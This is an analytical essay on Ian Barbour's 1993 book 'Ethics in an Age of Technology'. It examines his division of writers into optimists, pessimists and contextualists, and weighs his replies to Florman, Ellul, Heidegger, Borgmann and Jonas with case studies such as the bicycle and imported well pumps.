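# Ian Barbour's Three Views of Technology: Liberator, Threat or Instrument of Power

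## The book, the question and the three answers

Ian Barbour (1923–2013) was an American physicist and scholar of religion who turned to the ethics of technology in mid-career. He opened his book *Ethics in an Age of Technology* (1993) by sorting writers on modern technology into three groups. Optimists see technology as a liberator from hunger, disease, toil and poverty. Pessimists see it as a threat to freedom, community and authentic human life. Contextualists see it as an instrument of power. They think social interests shape technology and technology shapes society in turn, so its effects depend on who designs and controls it. Barbour considered himself a contextualist.

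Ian Barbour earned a doctorate in physics at the University of Chicago, where he was a teaching assistant to Enrico Fermi, and then a divinity degree at Yale, according to the Gifford Lectures' biography, *Ian G. Barbour*. From 1955 he taught physics and religion at Carleton College in Minnesota. Carleton credits him as a founder of its Science, Technology and Public Policy program, and he later held a chair there in science, technology and society.

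The book came out of the Gifford Lectures, an endowed series on religion and philosophy at the Scottish universities. Barbour gave two sets at Aberdeen between 1989 and 1991. The first, on what the methods and theories of science mean for religion, became *Religion in an Age of Science* (1990), and the second became this one, published in 1993. In his *Acknowledgments*, Barbour says that many of the topics came from courses at Carleton and that earlier versions of parts of chapters 1, 2, 3 and 9 appeared in his *Technology, Environment, and Human Values* (1980). The endnotes to the first chapter, *Views of Technology*, list many titles from the 1960s, 1970s and early 1980s but only a few from around 1990, so the debate he maps is largely the one of those earlier decades.

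The American Academy of Religion gave the lectures its award for excellence in 1993 and held a symposium on them the next year. Ernest Simmons (1996) summarizes four responses to the ethics volume in his *Guest Editor's Introduction* to the issue of the journal *Zygon* that printed the papers. None of the four responses takes the optimists' side. Two of the respondents, the theologian Roger Shinn and the philosopher Frederick Ferré, had read the manuscript in draft. A third, the religion scholar Robert Stivers (1996), wondered in *Birds, Barbour, and Boats* whether someone who differed more from Barbour should have responded instead. The respondents were Barbour's allies, which matters when weighing their agreement with him.

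### Harm from things working normally

Barbour grants in the preface that modern technology has brought more food, better health, higher living standards and better communications. He then names four disasters of the 1980s: the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, the chemical disaster at Bhopal and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He writes that they were reminders that large systems are vulnerable to human error and technical malfunction. But he attributes most of the harm to "the normal operations of agricultural and industrial systems". Farming that relies heavily on chemicals raised yields but polluted the water. Fossil fuels put carbon dioxide into the atmosphere. Large corporate farms displaced family farms, and automated machines replaced machine-tool operators.

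This choice of emphasis matters because engineers can respond to an accident with a sounder valve or a stricter procedure, but when a system does damage while running as its builders intended, there is no fault to repair. One then has to ask who wanted it to run that way and who bears the harm.

Barbour says that technology often harms different people from those it benefits. A chemical plant benefits its customers and stockholders while its wastes put the neighbors at risk. Giant tomato harvesters bring profits to food processors and large landowners, but cause smallholders to lose their land and farm workers to lose their jobs. Biotechnology firms and laboratories work mainly on the diseases of rich societies, though tropical diseases affect far more people. By his figure, one citizen of the United States consumes as much of the world's limited resources as fifty citizens of India.

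Distance in space or time makes the mismatch worse. Acid rain from German factories damages Scandinavian forests. Refrigerants released in one country thin the ozone layer over people half a world away, and radioactive waste from today's power plants will endanger anyone exposed to it ten thousand years from now. A Scandinavian forester has no vote in Germany, and people not yet born cannot vote or refuse to buy a product. Barbour concludes that traditional ethics offers little guidance on such harms and that the evaluation of technology has to be "global, anticipatory, and interdisciplinary".

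He also thinks technical capacity is going to the wrong places. He reports that, when he was writing, a billion people were malnourished while some nations had crop surpluses. He adds that half the world's scientists and engineers worked on defense-related research, and many of the rest on luxuries for the privileged.

### What counts as technology

Near the start of the first chapter, *Views of Technology*, Barbour defines technology as the "application of organized knowledge to practical tasks" by "ordered systems of people ...". He wants the definition to be broad, and he gives a reason for each phrase.

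"Organized knowledge" includes technologies that grew out of practical experience and invention as well as scientific theory. "Practical tasks" covers services, such as communications and computing, as well as the making of goods. "Ordered systems of people and machines" includes social institutions as well as hardware. In the case of the tomato harvester, Barbour's definition covers both the machine and the arrangement of growers, processors and work crews that makes it worth buying, while a narrow definition would cover only the machine. Under Barbour's definition, evaluating the technology therefore includes evaluating the loss of jobs.

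Barbour adapted the definition from Arnold Pacey, a historian of technology, who had included "living things" among the ordered systems to cover agriculture, medicine and biotechnology. Barbour dropped the phrase because he thought "practical tasks" already covered those fields. "Practical tasks" does cover the fields, but less obviously the organisms themselves, and the omission is a little odd in a book that goes on to defend respect for all forms of life. For comparison, Barbour quotes Ferré's definition, "the practical implementation of intelligence", which is wider still but does not explicitly include organizations. Stivers would have liked the definition to state the modern link between technology and science, though he found "organized knowledge" close enough and more inclusive.

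Barbour's definition counts organizations as part of technology, so it somewhat favors the view that technology is an instrument of power. The advantage is limited, because writers in the other two camps also look well beyond hardware. The French social critic Jacques Ellul, the most thoroughgoing of Barbour's pessimists, wrote about "technique", the drive for efficient, rational methods in every area of life, of which machines are only one part. The sociologist Daniel Bell, whom Barbour places with the optimists, was chiefly interested in experts and the institutions that employ them.

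However, the breadth of Barbour's definition makes a single verdict for or against technology hard to defend, since the word covers both steel mills and computerized offices. Barbour says another advantage of the definition is that it reminds readers of the major differences among technologies.

### The three views

The chapter opens with three quotations that match the three views in order. Charles Susskind, a historian of technology, expects technology to solve the problems it causes. John Zerzan and Alice Carnes, editors of a collection of critical essays, write that "our enslavement to the machine has never been more complete". C. S. Lewis observes that man's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument.

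The table puts the positions side by side, mostly in the terms that Barbour uses at the end of the chapter.

| View | Verdict on technology | Who or what controls it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimists:** technology as liberator | Mainly beneficial; its side effects have technical solutions | The market, through consumers' choices, with experts to handle the side effects | Press ahead, and let government regulate only the most harmful impacts |
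| **Pessimists:** technology as threat | Dehumanizing, whatever comforts it brings | Typically nobody: the system runs by its own logic and shapes politics too | Protest, and begin with one's own way of life |
| **Contextualists:** technology as instrument of power | Ambiguous; the effects depend on the social setting | Those with economic and political power, chiefly in corporations and government agencies, though citizens can contest it | Redirect it, mainly through democratic politics, toward human needs and environmental protection |

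Stivers describes the contextualists, in the third row, as "those in between". That is true of their verdict on technology, but on the question of control they have an answer of their own. Barbour remarks that the other two groups both give little emphasis to politics, and they do so for opposite reasons. Those who see technology as a liberator think the market and the experts already guide it well enough, while those who see it as a threat think the technological system has absorbed politics along with everything else, so politics can't control it. Barbour's own position requires both groups to be wrong about this.

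"Ambiguous" also does not mean neutral. On the neutral view, the ethics of a tool depends entirely on how people use it. Shinn (1996), in *Exploratory Ethics*, counts this among the beliefs that Barbour rejects, along with faith in the technical fix and the idea of technology as an alien force. Shinn writes that technology in general is "ambivalent rather than neutral", because designers build their values into it. The contextualists differ from common sense largely on this point.

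Barbour acknowledges that the writers don't all fit neatly into the rows. Pessimism often, but not always, goes together with technological determinism, the thesis that technology determines social change and society can only adapt. Some determinists welcome the changes they foresee, and some pessimists believe that people have real choices but expect them to miss those choices out of greed. Karl Marx is also hard to place. His account of the factory worker's alienation influenced the pessimists, but Barbour puts him with the contextualists because Marx blamed capitalist ownership for the alienation and expected the same machines to do good under communism.

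### Nine values and the plan of the book

Barbour judges technologies by nine values. The individual values are food and health, meaningful work, and personal fulfillment. The social values are social justice, participatory freedom, and economic development. The environmental values are resource sustainability, environmental protection, and respect for all forms of life. He hopes that people of different philosophies and religions can use these values to debate policy, but he also tries to show that the Christian tradition offers a distinctive perspective on each.

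The three camps give different weight to the values on the list, in Barbour's summary. The optimists stress economic development. The pessimists typically put personal fulfillment highest, and they also care about meaningful work and the sustainable use of resources. The contextualists are more likely to give prominence to social justice. Optimists and contextualists both value participatory freedom, Barbour's term for a share in the decisions that affect one's life, but they understand it differently. For most optimists its most important form is economic freedom in the marketplace, while for contextualists it is a say in politics and at work. The dispute over technology is therefore partly about facts, above all who controls it, and partly about which values to put first. For example, someone could accept Barbour's account of power and still rank economic growth above equality.

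Of the nine, he identifies justice, participation and sustainability as particularly important and often neglected in decisions about technology. Justice and participation are the contextualists' priorities, but in his summary he describes the pessimists as "dedicated to resource sustainability", which supports his remark that he owes them many insights. He had chosen these three long before the Aberdeen lectures. *Publications by Ian G. Barbour* (1996), a bibliography in the same issue of *Zygon*, lists a 1979 article, "Justice, Participation and Sustainability at MIT", and another from 1980 with nearly the same title. The wording echoes the World Council of Churches' studies of "a just, participatory and sustainable society", in which Shinn took part.

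Part 1 of the book, "Conflicting Values", has one chapter each on the three views, the six human values and the three environmental ones. Shinn takes the title of Part 1 as a clue that Barbour is mainly concerned with cases where people do not know what is right because the goods at stake conflict, rather than cases where they know but lack the will to act. Shinn thinks Barbour also recognizes that a corrupt will is often involved in these conflicts.

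Part 2 applies the values to agriculture, energy and computers. The *Contents* page shows how closely, with energy sections called "Oil and Global Justice", "Solar Energy and Sustainability" and "Decentralization and Participation". The computer chapter runs from automation and privacy to artificial intelligence. Most of the examples are American, but Barbour includes comparisons from Europe and Japan, and each case study has a section on the Third World. He leaves out medical technology because medical ethics already had a much larger literature. According to the Gifford Lectures archive's summary, his recommendations include efficient farming that does not neglect the environment, a combination of renewable energy and conservation, and access to computers for the "information-poor".

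Part 3 is about controlling technology. Barbour begins with damage to the global environment, genetic engineering and new weapons, which he considers unprecedented powers. He then argues that citizens can take part in governing technology even when the questions are highly technical. In the last chapter, he evaluates appropriate technology, which is small or intermediate in scale and suited to local skills, resources and control, and considers more frugal ways of living in industrial nations.

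All of this depends on the first chapter. Most of Part 3 would be unnecessary if the optimists were right, since the market and the experts would be enough, and it would be futile if the strictest pessimists were right. Barbour therefore needs the third view to be right, but it is the only one he doesn't challenge. The chapter has sections called "A Reply to the Optimists" and "A Reply to the Pessimists", but no reply to the contextualists.

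## Technology as liberator and technology as threat

### What the optimists claim

In the Gifford Lectures, Barbour lists four benefits that optimists see in technology. The most basic is a higher standard of living. Better medicine, sanitation and food more than doubled the average life span in industrial nations within a century, and machines took over much of the backbreaking work. Optimists stress that low-income families in those countries doubled their standard of living in a generation, while critics point out that these families' incomes hardly changed relative to other people's.

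The second benefit is choice. People can pick from more jobs, products and places to live, and birth control lets couples decide when to have children and how many. The third is leisure. Shorter working hours leave time for education, the arts, sport and community life, and optimists expect people to move beyond materialism once they have met their material needs. The fourth is better communications. Some enthusiasts suggested that citizens could vote in instant referendums by dialing numbers on telephones linked to computers.

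Samuel Florman, an engineer and author, makes the fullest case for technology as liberator in Barbour's chapter. He thinks the critics have romanticized the past. In his account, rural people were poor, their work was brutal and their roles were rigid, and they moved to the cities to escape "the tedium and squalor of the countryside". Cars, he says, let people go where they like. He also holds that few industrial workers feel alienated and that many prefer a comfortable routine to the pressure of making decisions. He sees technology as the product of human choice because it responds to public demand in the marketplace.

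Florman grants that every technical advance carries risks to health and the environment. Engineers can reduce the risks, but always at a cost, and consumers often gain more from growth and lower prices than from extra safety. Florman also favors technical fixes for social problems, because changing people's behavior or winning political agreement is often harder. Another argument is moral, since halting technological development now would mean accepting the present levels of hunger and disease.

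Florman thinks experts should make decisions about technology. He argues that no citizen can know enough about acid rain or radioactive waste, so public debate produces only anxiety and erratic policy. Yet he trusts people to guide technology as customers. These positions are hard to reconcile, because customers can guide technology well only if they understand the risks of what they buy, and those risks are no easier for customers to understand than for voters.

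Daniel Bell gives experts an even larger role. He expects a postindustrial society in which knowledge replaces property as the basis of power, and scientists, engineers and other specialists settle policy on technical grounds. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit paleontologist, gave this hope a religious form. He expected electronic communication to join human minds in a global layer of thought, the "noosphere", and genetics to let humanity steer its own evolution. Barbour admires the scope of this vision but objects that Teilhard ignores the economic institutions that control the direction of technology.

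### Barbour's replies to the optimists

Barbour gives six replies to the optimists, and most of them bear directly on Florman. He begins with environmental costs and human risks, which he thinks the optimists dismiss too quickly. Shipyard workers breathed asbestos in the early 1940s, but the rise in their death rates became evident only in the late 1960s. Florman's trade between safety and price assumes that someone knows the risk when the trade is made, and here the risk became known about twenty-five years too late. By then a technical remedy could protect only later workers. Barbour concedes that pollution controls can treat many industrial wastes, so his objection is more about when remedies arrive than whether they exist.

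His second reply is that environmental damage is a symptom of alienation from nature. He writes that many engineers train in the physical sciences and think of living things as mechanisms, and that others spend their working lives among machines. This is the weakest of the six replies because it generalizes about attitudes, Barbour admits exceptions, and an optimist could answer that an engineer can clean a river just as well without feeling close to nature.

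The reply about concentrated power is harder to dismiss. Only fairly rich groups and nations can afford the latest technology, so it has often widened the gap between rich and poor. Barbour also doubts that the world has enough resources for every nation to live as the industrial nations do. If he is right, the optimists cannot simply promise that the poor will get the same benefits later.

Florman prefers large systems because they are usually more efficient. Barbour answers that they are also fragile, and cites the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where human error combined with faulty equipment and poor design. Large systems also need a lot of capital and employ few people, which adds to unemployment in many countries. Barbour adds that many systems owe their size as much to subsidies, tax policies and corporate interests as to real savings from scale. If so, their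 market success is poor evidence that they are efficient.

Barbour opposes rule by experts, arguing that people with power seldom use it objectively when their own interests are at stake. He includes planners who believe they are acting for everyone, citing the French and Russian revolutions. An expert may know more than a citizen about how radioactive waste behaves, but cannot work out from that knowledge how much risk the people living near the waste ought to accept.

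The last reply concerns the linear view, which assumes that influence runs one way, from science to technology to society. The 1933 Chicago world's fair expressed this view in its slogan, "Science Finds—Industry Applies—Man Conforms." On this view, the market supplies whatever guidance technology needs. Barbour accepts private ownership and a market economy, but he sees three faults in the market as a guide. The luxuries of a few rich people count for more than the basic needs of many poor people. Prices leave out many social and environmental costs. And economists discount future harms at the current rate of interest, which makes distant harms count for very little. At 5 percent a year, for example, a $1 million loss 100 years from now counts as about $7,600 today.

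### What the pessimists fear

Barbour's chapter covers only the pessimists' complaints about technology's effects on people and leaves the environmental ones for later. Several of the five he lists contradict a benefit that optimists claim. For example, optimists say technology gives people more choice, but pessimists say it leads to uniformity because factories turn out standard products, mass media spread a single national culture, and organizations reward docile workers. Pessimists also object to narrow standards of efficiency. They argue that an organization pursuing one measurable goal tends to ignore side effects and harm to people, and that advertisers then create demand for whatever it produces.

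A third complaint is impersonality. Bureaucracies spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it personally, and surveillance and psychological conditioning make people easier to manipulate. The fourth complaint is that technology has become uncontrollable, because separate technologies now form an interlocking system with its own momentum. Barbour mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, who could start the enchanted broom but not stop it.

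The fifth complaint, that work is alienating, contradicts a factual claim of Florman's. Studs Terkel, who interviewed Americans about their jobs, and others found widespread resentment and powerlessness among industrial workers. Marx had blamed capitalist ownership for this alienation, but other writers saw it in state-run economies too, and so blamed the division of labor and hierarchical management. Barbour gives no figures for Florman's claim or Terkel's, but he notes that professionals, skilled tradespeople and family farmers are much more satisfied with their work.

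### Ellul's argument

Jacques Ellul turned the fourth complaint into a complete theory. His theory starts from technique, which he defines in *The Technological Society* as the sum of all rationally devised methods, in any activity, that have "absolute efficiency" for their time. A machine is the purest example, but police files, propaganda campaigns and vocational guidance are techniques too.

Ellul then argues that nobody really chooses between techniques. Once specialists have measured two methods and found one more efficient, the answer is as settled as whether four is greater than three. The person who seems to choose is only "a device for recording effects and results".

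Ellul thinks that people who rely on tradition or moral judgment lose to people who use techniques, the most efficient means. If they adopt these techniques themselves, they may win, but they give up the freedom they wanted to protect. For example, he thinks culture, religion and education cannot withstand propaganda, so its opponents must make propaganda of their own.

Technique also grows without anyone planning it. Thousands of people make small improvements, and a method from one field proves useful in others, as when operational research spread from military decisions to decisions of every kind.

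When technique causes suffering, specialists respond with more technique. Ellul imagines a worker who has to keep pace with a machine. An efficiency expert saves the worker's energy by turning each movement into a reflex. A psychologist finds this subjection to the machine intolerable and draws up a program to free the worker, covering the worker's whole life as well as the job. The worker now has an easier time, but only by following the program exactly.

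Finally, the system absorbs protest. Ellul grants that surrealism and Henry Miller's erotic novels express deep passions, but says they "question nothing, menace nobody". A revolutionary book needs a publisher, and the publisher needs to make a profit, so the author can cause a scandal, which improves sales, but must avoid the public's real taboos.

Ellul's argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody chooses, which is open to doubt. The American philosopher Albert Borgmann objects, as Jonathan Lipps explains in the Ellul Forum (2019), that efficiency is an incomplete idea, because a method is efficient only relative to a goal that someone has already fixed. One of Ellul's own examples supports the objection. He mentions the decision to abandon some systems of high production for steadier output, even if each person produces less. Ellul treats this as a plain improvement in method, but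 each system is better on one measure and worse on the other, so someone had to decide that steadiness mattered more than quantity.

Barbour calls the political scientist Langdon Winner's version of the argument that technology is autonomous a sophisticated one. Winner holds that if the demands of the technical system determine decisions, it makes little difference whether politicians, experts, executives or socialist managers are nominally in charge. Large systems extend their control over resources and markets to keep running smoothly, and people end up adapting their goals to the techniques they have.

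### Did Ellul leave a way out?

Barbour concludes that Ellul "ends with a technological determinism" and "offers us no way out". Some passages support this reading. In the last chapter of the book, Ellul (1964) writes of the technical world that "it is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided".

In his foreword to the American edition, however, Ellul denies that he is a fatalist and calls his account a forecast of what is probable. He names three things that could prove it wrong: a general war, an act of God, or a growing number of people who see the threat and resolve to assert their freedom. He does not deny that individual freedom exists, but says it does not show up in the collective trends he is describing. He also urges readers to resist in their work, families and religious lives.

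Barbour is therefore right that Ellul has no program. Ellul himself sees "not even a beginning of a solution" in the present situation. But when Barbour calls technique "inescapable" in Ellul's account, he goes further than the foreword does. Ellul's hope that enough people might wake up is close to Barbour's own. They disagree about political action, which Barbour thinks is the main way to change society. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, an essay on Ellul's book, recounts that Ellul served for less than a year on Bordeaux's city council and came away believing that political action cannot change society.

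Barbour reports that some interpreters find in Ellul's later writings a "very guarded hope" that a radical Christian freedom might transform technology in the long run. He adds that Ellul never spells out this transformation because Ellul believes the outcome is in God's hands. In *Technological Pessimism*, Wauzzinski (1994) partly agrees with the hopeful interpreters. He still classes Ellul as a pessimist, but after reading Ellul's theological books he came to think the charge of determinism was superficial. Ellul meant his theology to answer his sociology, and according to The New Atlantis he complained that nobody read the two together.

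In later essays Ellul called for an "ethics of nonpower", under which people would agree not to do everything they are able to do. The New Atlantis notes that he left unclear how this ethic would take effect, and Barbour had much the same reservation. That reservation does not settle whether Ellul was right about technology, and two of Barbour's respondents in 1996 partly agreed with him.

### Heidegger, Borgmann and Jonas

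In the main text of his first chapter, Barbour mentions the German philosopher Martin Heidegger only as a source of Borgmann's ideas. Heidegger does not fit easily among the pessimists. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he accepts that technology is a means to human ends but thinks this definition misses the essence of technology. He regards technology as a way of "revealing", meaning a way in which things become apparent to people.

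Heidegger contrasts an old windmill, which turns when the wind blows and stores nothing, with modern industry, which demands energy from nature that it can extract, store and distribute. A wooden bridge joined the banks of the Rhine for centuries, but a hydroelectric plant in the current turns the river into a supplier of water power. The vacation industry keeps even the scenery on call for tour groups. Heidegger calls things in this condition "standing-reserve", a stock of resources kept ready for further use. "Enframing" is his term for the way of revealing that summons people to treat everything as such a stock. People take part in it, but they did not invent it and do not control it.

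For Heidegger, the danger is that this way of seeing drives out all others and that people are eventually seen as stock too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. Yet he writes that "there is no demonry of technology", and he rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and rebelling helplessly against it. He hopes that reflection, and perhaps art, may open another way of seeing, although he doubts that human action alone can remove the danger.

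According to the Ellul Forum article, Borgmann thinks modern devices make goods available instantly, everywhere, safely and easily, and in doing so separate those goods from the activities that used to surround them. Heating with a wood stove meant cutting wood in the forest and gathering as a family in one room, whereas central heating supplies only the heat. Barbour cites Borgmann's example of the fast-food restaurant, which replaces the family meal, an occasion for conversation and celebration.

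Florman's charge of romanticizing the past is partly fair here, since chopping wood and cooking dinner took work. But Borgmann does not want to return to the past. He would keep some large-scale industry, especially for transportation and communication, and encourage small local enterprises in crafts, health care and education. He wants technology to play a supporting role in lives centered on activities such as making music, hiking and gathering with friends.

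The philosopher Hans Jonas worries more about the reach of modern technology than about its effect on daily life. Its consequences extend far into the future, and it changes too fast for people to learn by trial and error. Since the stakes are so high and predictions so poor, Jonas proposes that we "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He argues that policy should seek the least harm rather than the greatest good, and that it should rule out genetic tampering with human nature and any policy that carries even a remote chance of human extinction in a nuclear war.

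The asbestos case shows why such caution is attractive. If followed strictly, however, the rule could block technologies that would relieve hunger and disease, which is why Florman favors pressing ahead. Unlike Ellul, Jonas also assumes that governments can restrain technology.

### Barbour's replies to the pessimists

Barbour first answers that technologies differ too much for anyone to condemn them wholesale, a point that follows from his broad definition of technology. He cites a survey of journal articles which found that philosophers and historians of broad trends often claim that technology determines history, while scholars who study particular technologies usually notice the variety of interests that shape a design. He takes this as evidence against determinism. Ellul could reply that the pattern he describes appears only at the most general level, so a close study of one machine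 would miss it. The survey cannot settle this dispute, because it shows only that scholars' views tend to vary with the level at which they study technology.

Barbour next argues that people can redirect technology. He says that historical studies do not support the claim that its course is inevitable, and that legislation and assessing new technologies in advance offer ways to control it. He also warns that pessimism is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who believe they can change nothing will not try, and will leave the choices to technology's commercial sponsors. This is a good reason not to give up too early, but it does not show that the pessimists are mistaken. Ellul also wanted to rouse his readers, and called his book "a call to the sleeper to awake".

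The Jewish philosopher Martin Buber contrasted the detached "I–It" attitude toward things with the "I–Thou" relation between persons. In his third reply, Barbour concedes that when an attitude of calculation and control dominates a life, it shuts out "I–Thou" relations and the humility that religion requires. But he blames the preoccupation with material progress and "unqualified reliance on technology", rather than technology itself. He thinks people can make technology "the servant of human values" if they base their decisions about it on those values.

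This answers anyone who thinks machines are harmful in themselves, but it does not fully answer Heidegger, who argues that people who see technology as an instrument remain caught in "the will to master it". Technology treated as a servant is still an instrument. Barbour would need to explain why deciding to use technology for better ends is not another exercise of the same will, and the chapter does not address this.

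### The interests behind the two attitudes

Barbour treats optimism and pessimism mainly as positions reached by argument. Stivers objects that these positions also follow economic and political interests. He writes that most optimists support corporate capitalism and neoconservative politics, while pessimists often come from government and the universities, especially the liberal arts. He sees the same pattern in the debate over limits to economic growth. Nobody can yet verify where the limits lie, so people who are content with the present order tend to wish them away, and people who want to take power from business find them appealing. Stivers includes himself in the criticism. He complains about the power boats on Puget Sound but owns a small motorboat, and he built his house in bird habitat.

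In *Response to Critiques of Ethics in an Age of Technology*, Barbour (1996) agrees that ideological assumptions underlie the debate over limits to growth. He points out that his book had already described the optimists' confidence in new technology and free markets, and the pessimists' misgivings about both. He agrees only partly with Stivers, because he describes what each side assumes, while Stivers asks who gains from the assumption.

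Stivers offers his pattern as an observation and gives no survey to support it. The pattern only roughly fits Barbour's examples. Florman, an engineer, and Ellul, a law professor, match it, but Bell, a sociologist, and Teilhard, a priest, do not. Readers' interests may well explain why one takes the asbestos deaths seriously and another plays them down, but the number of workers who died does not depend on those interests.

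## Technology as an instrument of power

Contextualists look for the interests behind technology itself, whereas Stivers looked for those behind people's opinions of it. In his account of the contextualist view in the Gifford Lectures, Barbour says he thinks technologies are seldom neutral. Some tools do seem neutral, such as a knife, which can serve a surgeon or a murderer, or an isotope separator, which can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But most technologies are designed around the purposes of particular groups and institutions, and other purposes would have led to other designs. He adds that most designs still leave their users some choice.

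On the neutral view, it is enough to put a harmful machine in better hands, but if the machine's design carries a purpose, someone may have to design a different one. For example, a cooperative of smallholders that took over a giant tomato harvester would still own a machine suited to large farms and few workers.

In his first set of lectures, Barbour rejected the thesis that culture and interests determine the content of scientific theories, because he gave empirical data a major role. He thinks the parallel case for technology is "much stronger". People judge a design by what they want from it, which varies from person to person, while a theory has to fit the data whoever proposes it.

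### Three models and their policies

Barbour describes three models of how science, technology and society affect one another. The linear model is the one-way view he criticized the optimists for holding. In this model, governments have little to do because customers steer technology by what they buy.

In the determinist model, technology is the dominant force and even science mainly follows its needs. Barbour distinguishes several versions, which differ greatly in how much room they leave for politics. Strict determinism allows only one outcome, so policy could at most help people adjust to it. In a milder version, technological systems have very strong tendencies, which people could partly counteract if enough of them were committed to resisting. Some determinists hold that technology follows a single path only under capitalism, in which case the policy that matters is the choice of economic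 system. Others think technology forms an interlocking system whose logic extends to the institutions meant to control it, so new laws would also end up serving the system.

In the contextual model, science, technology and society each affect the other two, so it has six arrows where the linear model has two. Biotechnology grew out of research in molecular biology, but inventors developed the steam engine and the electric power system with very little help from new science. Astronomers, in turn, have depended on new technology, from optical telescopes to rockets.

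Society's influence on technology matters most for policy. If social goals can shape a design, so can public decisions, and these are best made before firms have committed themselves. Barbour therefore favors technology assessment, a procedure for judging the likely effects of a new technology before its deployment creates the vested interests and momentum "that make it seem uncontrollable". He also warns against forgetting technology's influence on society, which is especially important when a developing country imports a technology.

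Most social scientists now reject determinism, as Barbour does. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) treats this rejection as central to studying technology in its social setting. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) calls determinism "largely rejected in social science", though it mentions a softer version in which context moderates the effects of technology. It defines determinism as the claim that a technology causes certain changes whatever the context, so someone could reject that claim and still agree with Ellul that nobody steers technology as a whole.

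### Bicycles, spinning mules, pumps and typesetters

Barbour's best-known case is the bicycle. The sociologists of technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed that inventors in the late nineteenth century built many different types. The relative size of the wheels, the position of the seat, air tires and brakes were all disputed. The inventors had different riders in mind, including workers, vacationers and racers, and a racer who wanted speed would judge a bicycle differently from someone who wanted safety or comfort. A bicycle also affected its rider's self-image and social status. Barbour concludes that the model that won was not "logically or technically necessary".

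The bicycle case counts against strict determinism, since several designs were competing. It counts much less against the optimists, because Florman could describe the same history as makers offering rival machines and customers choosing among them. The winning model is now used in very different societies around the world, which suggests that it had practical advantages for most riders, so the choice was not necessarily arbitrary. A bicycle is also a small machine that people buy one at a time, while Ellul and Winner were writing about large systems. *Critical Constructivism* credits Pinch and Bijker with freeing the study of technology from determinism, but qualifies the praise by raising differences in power. The bicycle case, as Barbour tells it, shows little about those differences.

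Barbour writes that the spinning mule, a machine for spinning many threads at once, helped to break the unions of skilled textile workers in nineteenth-century England. He uses it to support the claim that employers replaced workers with machines to gain control over labor as well as to cut costs. But his one sentence on the mule reports only an effect, which a determinist could accept as another example of a machine reorganizing work. To show that the mill owners' interests shaped the machine, Barbour would need evidence that they passed over an equally cheap alternative because it would have left the unions strong. Control over labor and lower costs are also hard to separate as motives, since an employer who breaks a union can usually pay lower wages.

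Barbour takes the example of the well pumps from the historian Arnold Pacey. In the 1960s, Western experts advised people in India and what is now Bangladesh to import large drilling rigs and diesel pumps. By 1975, two thirds of these pumps were out of order because their users lacked the skills and maintenance networks to keep them running. This is good evidence that a machine's success depends on its setting, but weaker evidence that technology is an instrument of power. Pacey sees a subtle institutional bias in the experts' advice, but ignorance of local conditions would also explain the breakdowns. An optimist could also answer that the experts should have trained mechanics and supplied spare parts. Pacey wants to upgrade indigenous technologies instead. He may be right, but Barbour gives no breakdown rate for local pumps to compare with that of the imported ones.

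Barbour's most persuasive evidence concerns men's control of technical work. Typesetting once took physical strength and mechanical skill, and men did it. Men kept excluding women from the compositors' unions even after some of the work required only typing and formatting. Engineering stopped being heavy and dirty work, but few women entered it. In both fields the division of labor outlasted the technical reason for it, so the demands of the technology cannot explain it. Barbour also cites a study of three computerized industries in Britain. The women in them were low-paid operators, only men understood and controlled the equipment, and men almost never worked under a woman's supervision.

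These examples show who gets which jobs, but not that men's interests shape the machines. Barbour says that most technologies "add to the power of men", but he doesn't identify any design feature that has this effect. In *Thinking Toward a Future* (1996), another response in the *Zygon* issue, Mary Gerhart adds that the book does not explicitly address gender in its sections on agriculture and energy, though it does better on computers. Barbour supported her point in his reply, noting that women operated 7.5 percent of American farms but owned 40 percent of the farmland.

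### Who decides

In the Gifford Lectures, Barbour says that managers make most decisions about technology and serve the corporation or government agency that employs them. Experts work for the same organizations, whose goals are profit, growth or bureaucratic power. Daniel Bell, by contrast, expected disinterested experts to settle policy.

These organizations also depend on one another. Many companies could hardly survive without government contracts, and regulatory agencies recruit mainly from the industries they are supposed to regulate. Legislative committees, agencies and industries have formed alliances to promote nuclear energy and pesticides. A coalition of automakers, insurers, oil companies, labor unions and highway builders blocked American legislation to support railroads and public transit. The unions' role in this coalition does not fit a simple division between owners and workers.

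Barbour counts Marx and his followers as contextualists because they blame alienation on capitalist ownership rather than on technology. Their argument is about power, but it comes close to treating the design of technology as neutral, because it relies on changing who owns the machines rather than how they are designed.

The Soviet Union is a difficult case for the argument. Bernard Gendron, whom Barbour cites on Western Marxism, grants that Soviet workers were as alienated as American ones and Soviet factories as hierarchical. He argues that this was because a small group within the Communist party, rather than the workers, controlled production. But if designs carry purposes, another possible explanation is that a factory laid out for close supervision encourages hierarchy whoever owns it.

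Barbour thinks the organizations can sometimes be defeated. He says public opposition was as important as rising costs in stopping plans for new nuclear plants in almost all Western nations. He does not explain how he separates the two causes, and opposition can itself raise costs by delaying construction. Barbour's aim is to redirect technology, which is harder than stopping it because opponents of a power plant need not agree on what to build instead.

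Shinn worried more about Congress. He wrote that its members must vote on many matters they do not understand, while lobbies supply abundant technical expertise. He cited a *Newsweek* estimate that interest groups spent at least $300 million to defeat health care legislation in 1994, more than the Democratic and Republican presidential nominees of 1988 and 1992 had spent combined. Barbour replied that Congress had better access to independent experts than a generation earlier, but he agreed that the influence of money was getting worse. He proposed more public financing of television time for candidates and limits on their advertising spending, but admitted that members of Congress are reluctant to change a system that benefits them.

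### Good or bad, controllable or not

Barbour's three headings combine the question of whether technology is good or bad with the question of whether people can control it. Some determinists are optimists and some pessimists are not determinists, so an answer to one question does not imply an answer to the other. The table classifies some of his examples by both questions.

| | People can steer technology | People can only adapt to it |
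|---|---|---|
| **Mainly good** | Florman, who trusts customers to guide it through the market | The slogan of the 1933 Chicago fair, which ended "Man Conforms" |
| **Mainly bad** | Jonas, who wants policy to restrain it, and Borgmann, who wants to limit its role | Ellul and Winner, as Barbour reads them |

In the table, a slogan represents the optimistic determinists because Barbour mentions such people without naming any. Among the pessimists, his argument that technology is not inevitable applies to Ellul and Winner, but not to Jonas and Borgmann, who already believe that people can restrain technology. To answer those two, Barbour would have to dispute their values or their estimate of the harm.

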